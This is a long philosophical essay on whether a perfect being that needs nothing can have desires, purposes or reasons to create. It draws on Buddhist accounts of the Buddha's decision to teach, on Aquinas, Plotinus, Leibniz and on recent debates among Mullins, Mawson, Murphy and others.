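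If God looks at what people have done and gives them the lives they deserve, he prefers a just world to an unjust one. Even if play explains why he made a world, he then had a goal in making this one. If God is really like rain, he has no such preference, and lives differ only because of people's past actions, as plants differ because of their seeds. Herman objects that God, unlike rain, knows what is in the seed. A gardener who watered a seed knowing it was poisonous would be making a choice.

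Buddhist philosophers denied that there was a creator. In *The Tattvasangraha*, an eighth-century work, Shantarakshita argues that if another being prompted the creator, he was not independent, and if compassion moved him, he should have made the world absolutely happy. He adds in the next verse that before creation there was nobody to feel compassion for (trans. Jha 1937). Lucretius had made much the same point in Rome. Shantarakshita also argues in a verse against play as a motive, since someone who plays for amusement depends on his toys, as a child does. Ramanuja can reply that the toys exist only because God wills them, so the dependence is harmless.

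The point about compassion doesn't apply to the Buddha, because there were already unhappy people for him to help. But a version of Kumarila's question does. In *Tattva Sangraha Vol 1*, Kamalashila, a Buddhist commenting on Shantarakshita's verses, raises it about a teacher who had already attained all his ends. According to the verse he is discussing, the Buddha taught because he wished to benefit the world, and compassion had become part of his nature over countless ages.

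### The Buddha hesitates

According to the Buddha, craving (*tanha*, literally "thirst" in Pali) causes suffering. People crave pleasures and continued existence, and some crave an end to their existence. An awakened person no longer craves anything, so one might expect such a person to do nothing for the rest of his life.

In discourse 26 of the *Majjhima Nikaya*, a collection of his discourses, the Buddha tells his monks that he nearly chose not to teach. Soon after his awakening, he thought that what he had discovered was subtle and hard to see, and that people were too fond of their attachments to understand it. If he taught and nobody understood, it would be tiring and troublesome for him, so his mind inclined to inaction.

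The god Brahma Sahampati noticed this and was alarmed for the world. He appeared before the Buddha and begged him to teach, saying that some people had only a little dust in their eyes and would be lost if they did not hear him. Out of compassion, the Buddha looked over the world again and saw that people differed greatly in ability, like lotuses in a pond that stay under the water, reach the surface or stand clear of it. He then agreed to teach.

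He then had to decide whom to teach. He thought of Alara Kalama, a former teacher who would understand quickly, but learned that Alara had died seven days earlier. He next thought of another teacher, Uddaka Ramaputta, who had died the night before. So he set out for Benares to find five men who had once practised austerities with him. On the way he told a wandering ascetic named Upaka that he was awakened. Upaka said it might be so, shook his head and took another road.

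In this story, the end of craving doesn't determine whether the Buddha will act. He is just as awakened when he is inclined to do nothing as when he is walking to Benares to teach, and nobody suggests that either the hesitation or the teaching was a relapse into craving.

It is less clear what changed the Buddha's mind. He may have begun to care about people only when Brahma asked him to teach. But he had been reluctant because he thought nobody would understand, and Brahma replied that some people would. The exchange can therefore also be read as showing that he cared about people from the start but was too pessimistic about his chances. The Pali commentary suggests that he wanted Brahma to ask, so that people who worshipped Brahma would take the teaching seriously. That would make even his hesitation purposeful, though the explanation looks like an attempt to avoid attributing a mistake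 to him.

The Buddha in this story has a goal in the thin sense. He prefers teaching people who will understand to teaching people who won't, and he changes his destination when he hears that Alara, his old teacher, is dead. If he were acting only out of overflowing joy, he would have had no reason to check whether Alara was still alive.

### Wanting without craving

The simplest explanation is that craving is only one kind of wanting. Buddhists have another word, *chanda*, for an interest in doing something. Chanda can be bad, as when someone is keen on sensual pleasures, but it can also be wholesome. A monk's training requires him to rouse chanda to get rid of unwholesome states of mind.

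A Brahmin named Unnabha thought this was absurd. In a discourse in another collection, the *Samyutta Nikaya*, he visits the Buddha's attendant Ananda in a park and asks what the religious life is for. Ananda says that it is for giving up desire, and that desire is part of the method. Unnabha replies that the task would then never end. Ananda asks whether he had wanted to come to the park that day, and whether the wish subsided when he arrived. Unnabha says yes to both. Ananda says that a monk's desire for awakening subsides in the same way when he reaches it.

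This answers Unnabha's objection but makes it harder to explain why the Buddha taught after his awakening. Ananda's example fits the argument from lack because people want to be in the park only until they get there. An awakened person has already reached the goal, and would need some further desire to help others reach it. Later Buddhists supplied one by including unfailing chanda in their list of eighteen qualities that belong only to a Buddha.

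The Buddha also needs a motive that doesn't depend on any advantage to himself. Mark Siderits, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy, explains one using an argument by Shantideva, an eighth-century monk. Buddhists hold that there is no self, only a series of connected physical and mental events. If so, no pain has an owner, and the difference between my pain and yours can't be a reason to prevent mine and ignore yours. Either all pain is worth preventing or none is, and since everyone agrees that some is, all of it must be. A critic could instead deny that any pain matters, which is consistent with there being no self. But someone who accepts the argument can answer Avicenna, who asked whether another's recovery would be better for God or make no difference to him. They can say that the recovery is better without claiming that it is better for God.

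Caring about other people still exposes the nurse to disappointment. Discourse 137 of the *Majjhima Nikaya* describes the Buddha teaching pupils who may or may not listen. He is pleased when they all listen and not pleased when they don't, but in both cases he remains unmoved, mindful and fully aware. He prefers that they listen, but his peace of mind doesn't depend on whether they do.

On this account, a Buddha has a goal in the thin sense without craving. Whether he also has a desire in the thick sense depends on how much we include in it. Before he reaches Benares, the five men have not yet heard him, and he is in a state that makes him walk there, so he has a functional want for something that hasn't happened. He no longer has the painful part of wanting. If this description of a mind is coherent, someone can want what has not yet happened without being any worse off.

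### Acting without deliberation

Mahayana Buddhists, whose movement began around two thousand years ago, often described a Buddha as acting without effort or deliberation. They held that deliberation requires concepts and that a Buddha sees things without them. The *Ratnagotravibhaga*, a treatise on the potential for Buddhahood in all beings, compares a Buddha to the sun, which opens lotuses without deciding to, and to a wish-granting jewel, which gives people what they want without thinking about them. It also compares a Buddha to a reflection of the god Indra. If the floor were made of polished lapis lazuli, Indra's reflection would appear in it, and people who saw it might resolve to live better, though the reflection intends nothing.

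Chandrakirti, a seventh-century philosopher, compares a Buddha to a potter's wheel. The potter works hard to get the wheel spinning, and it then keeps turning and making pots without further effort. The potter's effort corresponds to the vows a future Buddha makes, over many lifetimes, to help others. A Buddha's actions therefore have a real purpose, but it was formed earlier in the same career, when there was still someone who wanted things.

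Someone can act without deliberating and still have a goal. A fluent speaker doesn't stop to consider where the verb goes, but she is still trying to tell us something, and if we look puzzled she will put it differently. A Buddha might act with the same fluency in everything. The potter's wheel doesn't adjust in this way, and keeps turning even if someone takes the clay away.

Kumarila objected to the idea on other grounds. Some Buddhists said that while the Buddha sat absorbed in meditation, teachings came out of the walls merely because he was nearby, as wishes come true near the jewel. Kumarila replied that nobody should trust such teachings, because the listeners couldn't know whether they came from the Buddha or from some demon amusing itself. He has a point, since we usually believe people partly because they mean to tell us the truth. But we also trust thermometers, which have no intentions,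 once we have checked them a few times. A Buddhist who found by testing that the advice from the walls worked could reasonably keep trusting it.

Paul Griffiths (1994), in *On Being Buddha*, reads the Mahayana descriptions as an attempt to say what the greatest possible being would be like. He concludes that such a Buddha has no plans or volitions and doesn't do one thing after another. On his account, people describe the Buddha as walking to Benares because an unchanging awareness appears to them that way, given their needs. Like Aristotle's mover, this Buddha has great effects on others without trying to have any. Its behaviour only looks purposeful, and Brahma's visit must also be part of the appearance, since a Buddha without volitions could never have hesitated.

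In *Buddhas as Zombies* (2011), Siderits asks whether consciousness might be a useful fiction, as Buddhists say the self is. In philosophy, a zombie behaves just as a person does but has no inner experience. Siderits draws on a theory from Kumarila's own school that we aren't directly aware of our thoughts and perceptions but infer that we have had them. If that is correct, we may believe we have an inner life because it is a convenient way of explaining ourselves. A Buddha who had seen through this belief might respond to people's suffering with great skill but have no inner experience.

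This sounds even bleaker than Griffiths's account, but it leaves more room for goals in the thin sense. On Griffiths's account, nobody works anything out or goes anywhere, whereas Siderits's Buddha could learn that Alara was dead, work out who else might understand, and go to Benares because less suffering ranks above more. He might even have a functional desire to get there.

Someone watching the road to Benares could not tell Siderits's Buddha from Griffiths's, even by changing the circumstances. If Alara had lived another month, Siderits's Buddha would have gone to see him. Griffiths's Buddha would not have gone anywhere, but Alara would still have seen a teacher arrive, because he was ready to understand.

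## The argument that a perfect being wills without lacking anything

Griffiths's Buddha is an unchanging awareness with no volitions. In *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century friar Thomas Aquinas describes a God who is also unchanging, but who wills, loves and rejoices. Aquinas accepted most of the argument from lack, including that people desire only what they don't have and that God desires nothing because he has everything. But he denied that whoever acts for an end must desire it, because he thought desiring is only one of the things a will does.

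### Resting in a good

Aquinas says that everything, even things without minds, tends towards its natural form when it lacks it and rests in that form when it has it. A sapling grows until it is a mature tree and then stays one. Animals have a similar inclination towards what they perceive as good through their senses. Beings with intellects are inclined towards what they understand to be good, and Aquinas calls this inclination will. They seek a good while they lack it and rest in it once they have it, and both are acts of will. God has an intellect, so he has a will. But the main object of God's will is his own goodness, which he always has, so he never seeks anything.

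Aquinas considers the objection that will is a kind of appetite, and that an appetite for what one doesn't have is an imperfection. He replies that appetite also includes loving and delighting in what one has. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he describes a good one already has as "rested in and clung to".

Clinging has to mean more than not looking for anything else, since a man who has forgotten that he lost his keys isn't looking for anything and doesn't value anything by that fact. The woman in the armchair clings to her warm room in that she would refuse to let anyone open the window. Nobody can offer God a similar change, so his attachment to his own goodness can't show itself in a refusal. The case for this attachment rests on an analogy with people. We go on loving things after we get them, and Aquinas thinks we usually love them more,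 unless we find out something unpleasant about them. This seems true of friends but not of many toys. Aquinas needs only one true case, though, because a person who values what she already has shows that valuing something doesn't require lacking it. The man listening to the last bar of the quartet is such a person. Even if he enjoys the music without desiring it, Aquinas would say that enjoying it is an act of will.

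Aquinas thinks the will is an inclination towards goodness from the start, so it is never neutral. *Absolute Simplicity* (Stump and Kretzmann 1985) contrasts this with the now more familiar idea of the will as a neutral capacity to choose among alternatives. Aquinas's view makes it easy for him to get from God's intellect to God's will, but someone who thinks a mind could understand goodness perfectly and not care about it will reject that first step.

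### Emotions without a body

Aquinas denies that God has passions, but he thinks some emotions can exist without being passions. His article *Whether love exists in God?* distinguishes the bodily change in an emotion, especially in the heart, from the attitude. In his example of anger, blood heats up around the heart and the person wants revenge. God has no body and so undergoes no bodily changes, so the important question is whether a perfect being could have the attitude without them.

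Joy is an attitude towards a good one has, and love is an attitude towards a good whether or not one has it, so a perfect being could have both. But desire is for a good one doesn't have, and sorrow is about an evil one suffers, so a perfect being can have neither. Anger presupposes sorrow over some injury, so a perfect being can't be angry either. When people call God angry, Aquinas takes them to be speaking metaphorically, because God's actions have effects like those of an angry person.

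Aquinas applies the same test to other emotions in *That the passions of the appetite are not in God*, a chapter of the *Summa contra Gentiles*. Hope is for a good still to come, fear is of an evil that might come, and repentance requires a change of mind. To envy someone is to see their good as harmful to oneself, which would be a mistake in God's case, and God makes no mistakes. Potters quarrel, he remarks, because each hinders the other's profits. God loses nothing when others gain, so he can rejoice in every good thing.

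A critic might doubt that what remains is love. Budziszewski, in *God's Love*, answers that love is primarily an attitude of the will, not a feeling. Aquinas defines it as willing someone's good, and adds that this must be for that person's own sake. A man who wants his wine kept safe so that he can drink it loves himself, not the wine. By this standard, a father who gets up at four in the morning to feed a baby loves the baby even if he feels only tired. The critic can reply that the father feels more at other times, and that we would worry about him if he never did. But we might worry because people who feel nothing for their children often neglect them, and God's will, unlike a tired father's, doesn't need feelings to keep it steady.

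Compassion is a harder case, because it seems to involve suffering along with someone. The Latin word for it, *misericordia*, combines the words for "wretched" and "heart". In his *Proslogion*, Anselm, later archbishop of Canterbury, asks how God can be compassionate if nothing can make him suffer. He reasons that if God's heart is not wretched, God isn't compassionate, and then it is hard to see where the wretched get their comfort. He answers that God is compassionate in our experience but not in his own. When God rescues people in misery and spares wrongdoers, they feel the effect of compassion, but he doesn't feel their distress.

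Compassion takes more than having the right effects. Rain may put out a house fire and save the family inside, but rain isn't compassionate. To be compassionate, God would also have to help people because they are suffering and because he wants them to be well. Anselm's answer is mainly about the effects, but Aquinas's account of love includes the wanting. Together they describe something like a surgeon who operates calmly but doesn't care any less about her patient.

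It therefore seems that someone can be concerned and help without being distressed. It is less clear that anyone can do so without being affected at all. The surgeon operates because she has noticed that the patient is bleeding, so the bleeding has affected her. If God would have acted differently had the people been well, their condition makes a difference to what he does. Anselm could say that God has always willed to help whoever is wretched, so that their misery determines who gets help without changing his will. God would still have to know who they are, and Creel's distinction between an unalterable will and unalterable knowledge allows his knowledge to depend on them. That would be a weaker kind of impassibility than Anselm seems to want. A grieving man may also want a friend to be sad with him more than he wants any help, and Anselm's God can't be sad with him.

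### Means and ends in a single act

Even if a perfect being can will its own goodness, it might be unable to will anything as a means to an end. Avicenna thought God couldn't aim at the world, because that would require a second act of will and God has only one. Aquinas agreed that God has only one act of will, but he thought that act was enough for God to aim at the world as well.

Aquinas compares willing with understanding. A student may understand the premises of an argument first and its conclusion later, in which case understanding the premises causes her to understand the conclusion. But if she sees the conclusion in the premises at a glance, she performs one act of understanding, which can't cause itself. She still knows that the premises support the conclusion. Similarly, someone may want to be healthy and, as a result, decide to take medicine. But God wills the end and the means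 in a single act, and part of what he wills is that the means should serve the end.

In Aquinas's example, God willed people to have hands so that their hands could serve their intellects. The purpose is a relation between the hands and the intellect, and God doesn't have to start from the intellect and work out that it needs hands. This seems coherent, and people do something similar. A strong chess player may see a whole combination at once, including that giving up the bishop opens the file for the rook. If so, an agent can have purposes without deliberating, and an unchanging being can have them too.

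But for Aquinas, the chain of purposes has to stop somewhere. People have hands to serve the intellect, and intellect so that they can be human. God willed them to be human so that they could enjoy him, or to complete the universe. No further created purpose explains this last step, which Aquinas says depends on "the simple will of God". To explain why God willed a universe at all, Aquinas has to appeal to God's goodness.

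### Goodness that spreads itself

According to Aquinas, natural things seek their own good, rest in it, and also spread it to other things as far as they can. The more perfect they are, the more they produce things like themselves. He thinks it is even more fitting for God's will to share its goodness.

This idea goes back at least to Plato's *Timaeus* (translated in 1929), where the maker of the world is free of envy and so wants everything to be as much like himself as possible. He finds visible things moving about in disorder and arranges them, because he thinks order is better. He also thinks that things with reason are finer than things without it, and that reason needs a soul, so he gives the world a soul. The disorder gives Plato's maker an obvious reason to act, but a God who creates from nothing doesn't have that reason.

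Augustine made the argument from envy into a dilemma in his commentary on Genesis. If God were unable to make good things, he would have no power, and if he were able but didn't, he would be envious. The second half is doubtful, because a rich man who never gives anything away is stingy toward the people around him, but before creation there was nobody else for God to give to. Lucretius made much the same point long before Augustine, and Shantarakshita made it some centuries after him.

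Plotinus, a third-century philosopher who saw himself as an interpreter of Plato, removed the deliberation altogether. He held that the source of everything, which he called the One, can't move towards anything because there is nothing for it to reach. In *The Three Initial Hypostases*, he concludes that it produced a divine mind without agreeing, deciding or moving in any way. He compares this to the way fire gives out heat, snow chills what is near it and perfume scents a room. He adds the general rule that "all that is fully achieved engenders". In *Enneads V,2 (MacKenna)*, he writes that the One seeks nothing, lacks nothing and has overflowed.

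These comparisons don't establish the general rule. Fire gives out heat by using up fuel, and perfume fades as it spreads, whereas the One is supposed to lose nothing. Mature animals reproduce, but a perfectly cut diamond produces no other diamonds. Snow doesn't choose to be cold, so if the comparisons were right, the One would have no goal even in the thin sense.

Dionysius, a Christian writer of around 500 who drew on this tradition, similarly says in *Concerning Good, Light, Beauty, Love, Ecstasy, Jealousy* that the Good sends out its rays as the sun does, "not as calculating or choosing". But he also says that God makes everything out of love, and that this love did not let itself remain unproductive. Aquinas, who often quoted Dionysius, took the comparison with the sun to mean only that God gives something to everything, without favourites. He insisted that God makes the world by will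 and not by natural necessity. One of his arguments is that things acting by nature produce a fixed kind of effect that matches what they are, as fire produces heat. God has no limits, so if he acted by nature he would have to produce something unlimited, which Aquinas thought impossible. Aquinas concluded that a limited world needs a will to set its limits. Plotinus could answer that whatever the One produces is less than the One.

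Aquinas could still borrow Plotinus's picture of a world flowing from its source. Soars argues in *Creation in Aquinas* (2024) that this picture fits the doctrine that God made the world from nothing, because the doctrine only denies that he made it from anything other than himself. This leaves open whether God could have kept his goodness to himself.

### Whether God could have refrained

Kretzmann, writing without Stump, argued that God isn't free to create nothing, because God is perfect goodness and goodness by its nature spreads itself. He allowed that God could still choose what to create. Aquinas had claimed more freedom for God. He held that God necessarily wills his own goodness, as we necessarily want to be happy, but doesn't necessarily will anything else. Someone who means to cross the sea has to take a ship, but someone making a journey he could do on foot doesn't have to take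 a horse. Similarly, on Aquinas's view, God's goodness is complete without a world, so God doesn't have to create one.

Rapaglia (2015), in *Must God create a world?*, defends Aquinas by distinguishing two kinds of cause. An efficient cause produces something, as a cook produces a meal. A final cause is what someone acts for, as the meal is what diners come to the table for. On Aquinas's view, goodness is what makes a thing desirable, so it acts mainly as a final cause. God acts for his own goodness, which is the only thing he has to will. Rapaglia thinks that Kretzmann instead treats goodness as an efficient cause, which pours out effects as a spring pours out water.

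This makes Aquinas consistent, but a good deal of what he wrote supports Kretzmann. When Aquinas explains why God wills other things, he says that perfect agents produce things like themselves, and that it belongs to the nature of will to share its good as far as possible. Those sound like claims about producing. If we read them as claims about what agents act for, they no longer imply that creation is necessary, but they also do less to explain it. C. E. Rolt, in a note to his translation of Dionysius, says that God attracts the world into existence by being what it desires. This can't be literally true, because a world that doesn't exist has no desires. Aristotle's account avoids this problem because the heaven that loves his mover already exists.

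Rapaglia has another reply, from Christian doctrine. God's goodness already spreads as far as it can within the Trinity, so it doesn't need a world to spread into. Cohoe (2022), in *To What Extent Must Creatures Return to the One?*, makes a related point by comparing Aquinas with Plotinus and Avicenna. All three believed that something flows necessarily from the source, and for Aquinas this is the Son, who proceeds from the Father inside God, so an external world is optional. Those who don't accept the Trinity can still treat it as possible that a being must express its goodness but need not make anything outside itself. However, if internal expression satisfies the principle that goodness spreads, the principle gives less reason to expect a world like ours.

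Other defenders of creation accept limits on God's freedom. Timothy O'Connor, whom Cohoe discusses, accepts that God inevitably creates something and thinks a creation would be deficient without creatures who can receive God's generosity. Cohoe replies that if God wants to make things better for such creatures, he seems bound to do everything possible to bring them to perfect union with him, since nothing would be better for them. God might have infinitely many ways of doing this, but choosing how to meet a requirement doesn't give him much freedom. Aquinas usually requires less of God. If God makes a mollusc, he owes it a world in which it can feed, grow and reproduce. But Cohoe notes that Aquinas also thinks nothing created could be better than the happiness of enjoying God, which suggests that a world with that happiness would be better than a world of molluscs. So a principle that requires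 God to create something may also determine much of what he creates.

Aquinas faces another difficulty because he thinks God is simple. If God has no parts and no features that he might have lacked, his will to create seems to be the same thing as God himself, and since God exists necessarily, his will to create seems necessary too. Aquinas says that God's willing the world is necessary only given that he wills it, just as Socrates must be sitting if he is sitting. Stump and Kretzmann defend this by arguing that the difference between what God wills absolutely and what he wills conditionally isn't a real division in God. They compare God to a man whose single act of flipping a switch turns on the light, wakes the dog and frightens a prowler. The comparison helps to explain how a simple God could have many effects, but the man could have left the switch alone, and then he would have been in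 a different state. Someone who believes in a perfect being without believing that it is simple can avoid this problem.

### An end already reached

Even if God is free to create or not, it is hard to say why he would create. Aquinas has shown that a being with no unmet desires could still love and enjoy its own goodness, so the argument from lack doesn't prove that a perfect being has no will. But his example of the horse doesn't fit God very well. A traveller who could go on foot still has somewhere to go, so he has a reason to choose some way of getting there. God's end is his own goodness, which he already has, so he doesn't need any means of reaching it.

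The same problem arises if we ask whether this God has a goal in the thin sense. He favours his own goodness, but it is equally present whether he makes a world or not. If that is all he favours, he ranks creating a world and creating nothing equally.

Aquinas would answer that God makes the world to share his goodness, not to obtain it. This describes generosity better than Spinoza allowed, and it doesn't imply that God gains anything. But it adds sharing to God's purpose, and while his goodness exists whatever he does, other things share in it only if he makes them. If he has to prefer that they share in it, Kretzmann was right that he must create. If he doesn't have to, we still need to know why he did create, which his contentment with his own goodness can't explain.

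Cohoe compares God's creating to an artist's. Bach's mastery of music explains why the Mass in B Minor exists, and Cohoe suggests we needn't also explain why he didn't write a different mass. That seems right about the choice between masses, but mastery doesn't explain why Bach wrote a mass at all, since someone equally skilled could have written nothing. Bach had his own reasons for writing it, and a God who already has everything would also need a reason, one that made creating worthwhile without making it wrong or irrational to create nothing.

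## Whether a being that needs nothing can have a reason to act

R. T. Mullins, a contemporary philosophical theologian, argued in 2020 that a God like Aquinas's could have no such reason. His target is classical theism, the view that God is timeless, immutable, impassible and simple. He takes a reason to be a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and argues as follows:

1. God is impassible.
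2. God is perfectly rational, so he always acts for a reason.
3. God created the universe.
4. So God created the universe for a reason.
5. If God is impassible, he created the universe for no reason.
6. So God created the universe for no reason.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, and Mullins thinks the best way to resolve the contradiction is to give up impassibility. Some classical theists have said instead that God created for no reason. Mullins replies that nobody can freely choose what they have no reason to choose, so this God would not have created freely.

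### Mullins's conditions on a reason to create

Line 5 is the controversial one. Mullins defends it by setting two conditions on God's reason for creating and arguing that no reason meets both without letting something outside God influence him. First, God could have created nothing and been just as perfect, so his reason can't have forced him to create. Second, God has no desire that creating would satisfy, which Mullins calls the No Unfulfilled Desires Constraint.

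Mullins draws three reasons for this constraint from classical theism. A perfectly happy God has no needs or desires that only something outside him could satisfy. A timeless and unchanging God can't first have a desire and then satisfy it. And a simple God can't have the feature of having satisfied a desire, because he might have lacked that feature, and a simple God has no features he might have lacked.

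The appeal to happiness repeats the argument from lack. The appeal to timelessness shows only that God can't want a world first and get it later. He might timelessly both want a world and have it, as the man leaning on the door wants it shut while it is shut, so the desire would never be unfulfilled. The appeal to simplicity is stronger, but it counts equally against a free decision to create, as Aquinas's difficulty with it showed.

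Mullins then considers possible reasons for God to create. A universe might contain valuable things, or creatures might benefit from existing. Mullins thinks an impassible God can't act on either reason, because both concern things outside God. The nineteenth-century theologian William Shedd thought the best universe was the one that gave God's attributes the most scope, which would include sinners because God can't show mercy unless someone has sinned. But to choose that universe, God would have to look through the possible ones for sinners, and what he found would influence him. God might instead have created simply to use his power, whatever the universe contained. Mullins answers that God would then have a desire that only creating could satisfy.

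God might have created to show creatures his glory, but he gains nothing by showing it, and if creatures gain, their benefit is again a consideration outside God. Appealing to God's own goodness brings back the problems that Aquinas and Kretzmann faced. God wills his own goodness whether or not he creates, so that goodness doesn't explain why he would create. And if goodness must spread itself, he has no choice about creating.

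The blog post *Impassibility and Arbitrary Creation* (2021) objects that impassibility is irrelevant to the question. Until God creates something, nothing else exists that could influence even a God who was open to influence. Mullins could reply that classical theists also deny that possible creatures influence God.

Schmid (2022), in *Classical Theism, Arbitrary Creation, and Reason-Based Action*, answers that acting on a consideration of something is different from acting on the thing itself. A composer who writes a duet because of how it will sound is acting on a thought of her own, since the duet doesn't exist yet. Schmid suggests that God knows his own power perfectly, and so knows everything that power could produce and what would be valuable about it. This knowledge is within God and comes only from God, so he can act on it without anything outside him moving him. That seems enough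 to defeat line 5 as Mullins defends it.

Schmid then gives a new argument from simplicity. Intentional actions depend on reasons. If God is simple, his act of creating is the same thing as his existence, so his existence would depend on a reason, but it isn't supposed to depend on anything. A simple God would also be the same internally whatever universe he made and whatever purpose he made it for, so only the universe itself could determine which purpose he had. He would be like an archer who shoots first and then paints a target around the arrow. Schmid offers this as a challenge to classical theists, not a refutation, and it doesn't apply to a perfect being that isn't simple.

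### Leibniz and the best of all possible worlds

Schmid points out that these arguments require only some reason to create, which needn't be stronger than every reason to do something else. The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz had a stricter requirement, that for every fact there is a sufficient reason why it is so and not otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom*, he illustrated this with a pair of scales, which don't move when the weights on each side are equal because there is no reason for one side to go down rather than the other.

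The English philosopher Samuel Clarke, who exchanged letters with Leibniz in 1715 and 1716, objected that agents are not passive like scales. Clarke argued that God had to put matter somewhere in space and, since every place was equally good, only his will could decide where. Leibniz thought such choices were impossible. When a man steps over a threshold with his left foot for no apparent reason, Leibniz supposed, the explanation is some perception or passion the man hasn't noticed. An omniscient God has no unnoticed perceptions, so Leibniz had to deny that God ever chooses between equally good options.

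Leibniz concluded that God chose the best of all possible worlds because it was the best. To preserve God's freedom, he called this choice morally necessary but not absolutely necessary. Choosing another world would have shown a lack of wisdom or goodness, but it would not have been a contradiction. William Rowe, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, argues that Leibniz isn't entitled to this distinction. Leibniz thought it absolutely necessary that a perfect God exists and that such a God chooses the best. Whatever follows from necessary truths is necessary, so God could not have chosen any other world.

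### Reasons that an agent may set aside

Spinoza thought God could have no reason to create anything other than himself, and Leibniz thought God's reasons left him no alternative. In *Why might God create?*, Mawson (2022) looks for a position between them. He borrows a distinction between requiring and justifying reasons from Mark Murphy, who took it from Joshua Gert. A requiring reason makes an act rationally necessary unless something counts against it. A justifying reason makes an act rational, but the agent may decline to do it without being irrational. For example, if Mawson has met all his obligations and has £100 left over, he has a reason to give it to charity, but he may spend it on a luxury instead.

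Mawson also imagines choosing a tie to wear with a white shirt and a grey suit. All the ties go equally well with them, but navy blue is his favourite colour, which gives him a reason to choose the navy one. If he picks a tie without thinking about its colour, he is less reasonable than he could have been, but he hasn't made a mistake. Mawson calls this acting whimsically, or for no reason, and classes it as arational but not irrational. Whims can also occur at more than one level. On an occasion that neither calls for a tie nor rules one out, he might wear one for no reason and also choose its colour for no reason.

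Mawson believes that God could create a world on a whim, though he knows this is controversial. One objection is that having no reason to do something is itself a reason not to do it. He answers with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The donkey would do better to pick one arbitrarily. But it has a good reason to eat something, and a being that needs nothing has no similar reason to create something. Wearing a tie when the occasion doesn't call for one is a better comparison. People do this, but as a referee pointed out to Mawson, "Well, why not?" may not explain why God created a world.

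Mawson's other suggestions do give God reasons. God might have had requiring reasons to create and equally strong requiring reasons not to. In Mawson's example, Stew has promised to meet Nick on time, but another friend, Tim, has a minor accident on the way. We can make the promise more solemn or the injury worse until Stew's reasons balance. He may then rationally go or stay, but he has to do it for Nick's sake or for Tim's, not because he would like a walk.

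Mawson doubts that God was in this position, because he thinks we have requiring reasons only where someone would be harmed or let down. If a man inherits an empty kennels and decides not to breed puppies there, he hasn't wronged any puppies. Mawson thinks God more likely had justifying reasons both for creating a universe and for not creating one. A universe adds kinds of value that God doesn't have, such as the courage of someone who overcomes temptation. But if God creates nothing, everything that exists is perfect, which also has some appeal.

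Aquinas needed a justifying reason of this kind, because it explains why God would create while leaving him free not to. It is also easier to reconcile with Mullins's constraint, since God can set the reason aside without having an unfulfilled desire. He never had to want what the reason favoured.

### Whether a perfect being has to care about anyone

In *God's Own Ethics*, Murphy uses the distinction to argue that a perfect being has no requiring reason to promote the welfare of its creatures. It may promote their welfare, but it "needs no reason not to", as he writes in *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*. The main limit he places on such a being is that it never intends evil.

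He argues that the usual explanations of why people should care about each other don't apply to a perfect being. Followers of Hobbes say that we are vulnerable and need each other's cooperation. Followers of Hume appeal to natural sympathy, and followers of Aristotle to what it takes to be a good member of our species. Some Kantians say that each of us is only one person among others. A perfect being has no needs, no feelings apart from its reasons, and no species, and if it is the source of everything else, it isn't just one person among others.

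The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that an all-knowing being knows which actions are best and is motivated by that knowledge, and that nothing can stop it from acting if it is also all-powerful. Murphy (2022), in *God is Not Best-Acting*, replies that Swinburne assumes there are moral truths about what it would be best for God to do. If there are none, even an all-knowing God would not know any. Another critic, Jeff Jordan, thinks it obvious that pointless suffering makes a world worse. Murphy answers that suffering is bad because of what it does to those who suffer, so it gives a reason to act only to someone who has reason to care about them.

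A perfect being could still have a requiring reason to care, even though the usual explanations fail. Shantideva argues that all pain is worth preventing, whoever has it. His argument doesn't depend on the helper's needs, feelings or species, so if it succeeds, it applies to a perfect being as much as to a monk. Murphy considers a similar view, that rational creatures have a value of their own which gives every rational agent a reason to help them, and calls it his opponents' best hope. He rejects it partly because he thinks all the goodness in creatures comes from God, and he finds it implausible that this goodness could bind God. But parents also bring their children into existence, and we don't think this leaves parents free to neglect them. Satta argues that creators have requiring reasons to promote their creatures' good, though the argument probably wouldn't persuade Murphy.

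A case from Erik Wielenberg shows how much Murphy has to accept. A perfect being wants a beautiful display of lights followed by a symphony, and to get them it makes a few people who live short lives in agony, though it doesn't intend their suffering as such. According to Wilson's *Murphy's Anselmian theism and the problem of evil*, Murphy allows that a perfect being might be able to do this, but says that the people in agony would owe it no allegiance.

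### Whether a world with creatures is better

Leibniz assumed that one world can simply be better than another. In *A Better Solution to the General Problem of Creation*, Skrzypek (2017) questions this, drawing on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's claim that whatever is good is good for someone. Skrzypek takes this to mean that one state of affairs is better than another only if someone who exists in both is better off in it. Only God exists both with and without creatures, and a perfect being can't become better off. A world with creatures is therefore no better than God alone, so God's goodness doesn't compel him to make one. This view makes a general rule about value out of Lucretius's question of what harm it would have done us not to be made.

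Even if God needs nothing, he could have had a reason to make a world, namely that it would be good for those who live in it. That reason would explain why he made the world, but not why he made it rather than making nothing. Skrzypek thinks that demanding the second explanation rules out free choice from the start, because a perfectly rational being with a sufficient reason to prefer one option would have to take it.

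However, the view seems to allow God too much. It implies that if one world contains happy people and another contains different people whose lives are nothing but suffering, neither world is worse, because only God exists in both. Skrzypek answers that God would owe something to the people he made, and that justice would forbid him to make the miserable ones. This stops God from making the second world, but it is still hard to believe that the second world is no worse than the first.

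Mawson reaches a similar conclusion without needing this claim. He accepts that one world can be better than another even if it is better for nobody, but he thinks this gives God only a justifying reason to make the better world. He compares God to a couple who could change their sperm and eggs before conceiving. They must not make a change that would leave their child prone to great suffering, but they don't have to make one that would slightly lower the child's risk of diabetes.

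There may be no best world for God to make. Mawson imagines a world containing one angel who enjoys the sight of God for ever, another in which the angel enjoys it twice as intensely, a third in which it enjoys it three times as intensely, and so on without end. Rowe thought that if there is no best world, a perfect creator is impossible. He held that if an all-knowing being makes a world when it could have made a better one, there could be a morally better being. If there is always a better world to make, this is true of any all-knowing creator, whichever world it makes.

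Mawson draws the opposite conclusion. If a world's being better always gave God a requiring reason to choose it, and no other reason opposed it, every choice among these worlds would be irrational. He assumes that a rational being always has at least one rational option, so a world's being better must give God either a weaker kind of reason or one that other reasons always balance. Rowe's principle is also doubtful when the difference is small. Suppose two people have purses that never run out. One gives a village a million pounds, and the other gives it a million and one. It would be odd to call the second a better person for that. But we would think less of someone with such a purse who gave the village three pounds, so Rowe's principle has some force when the difference is large.

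### One choice under three assumptions

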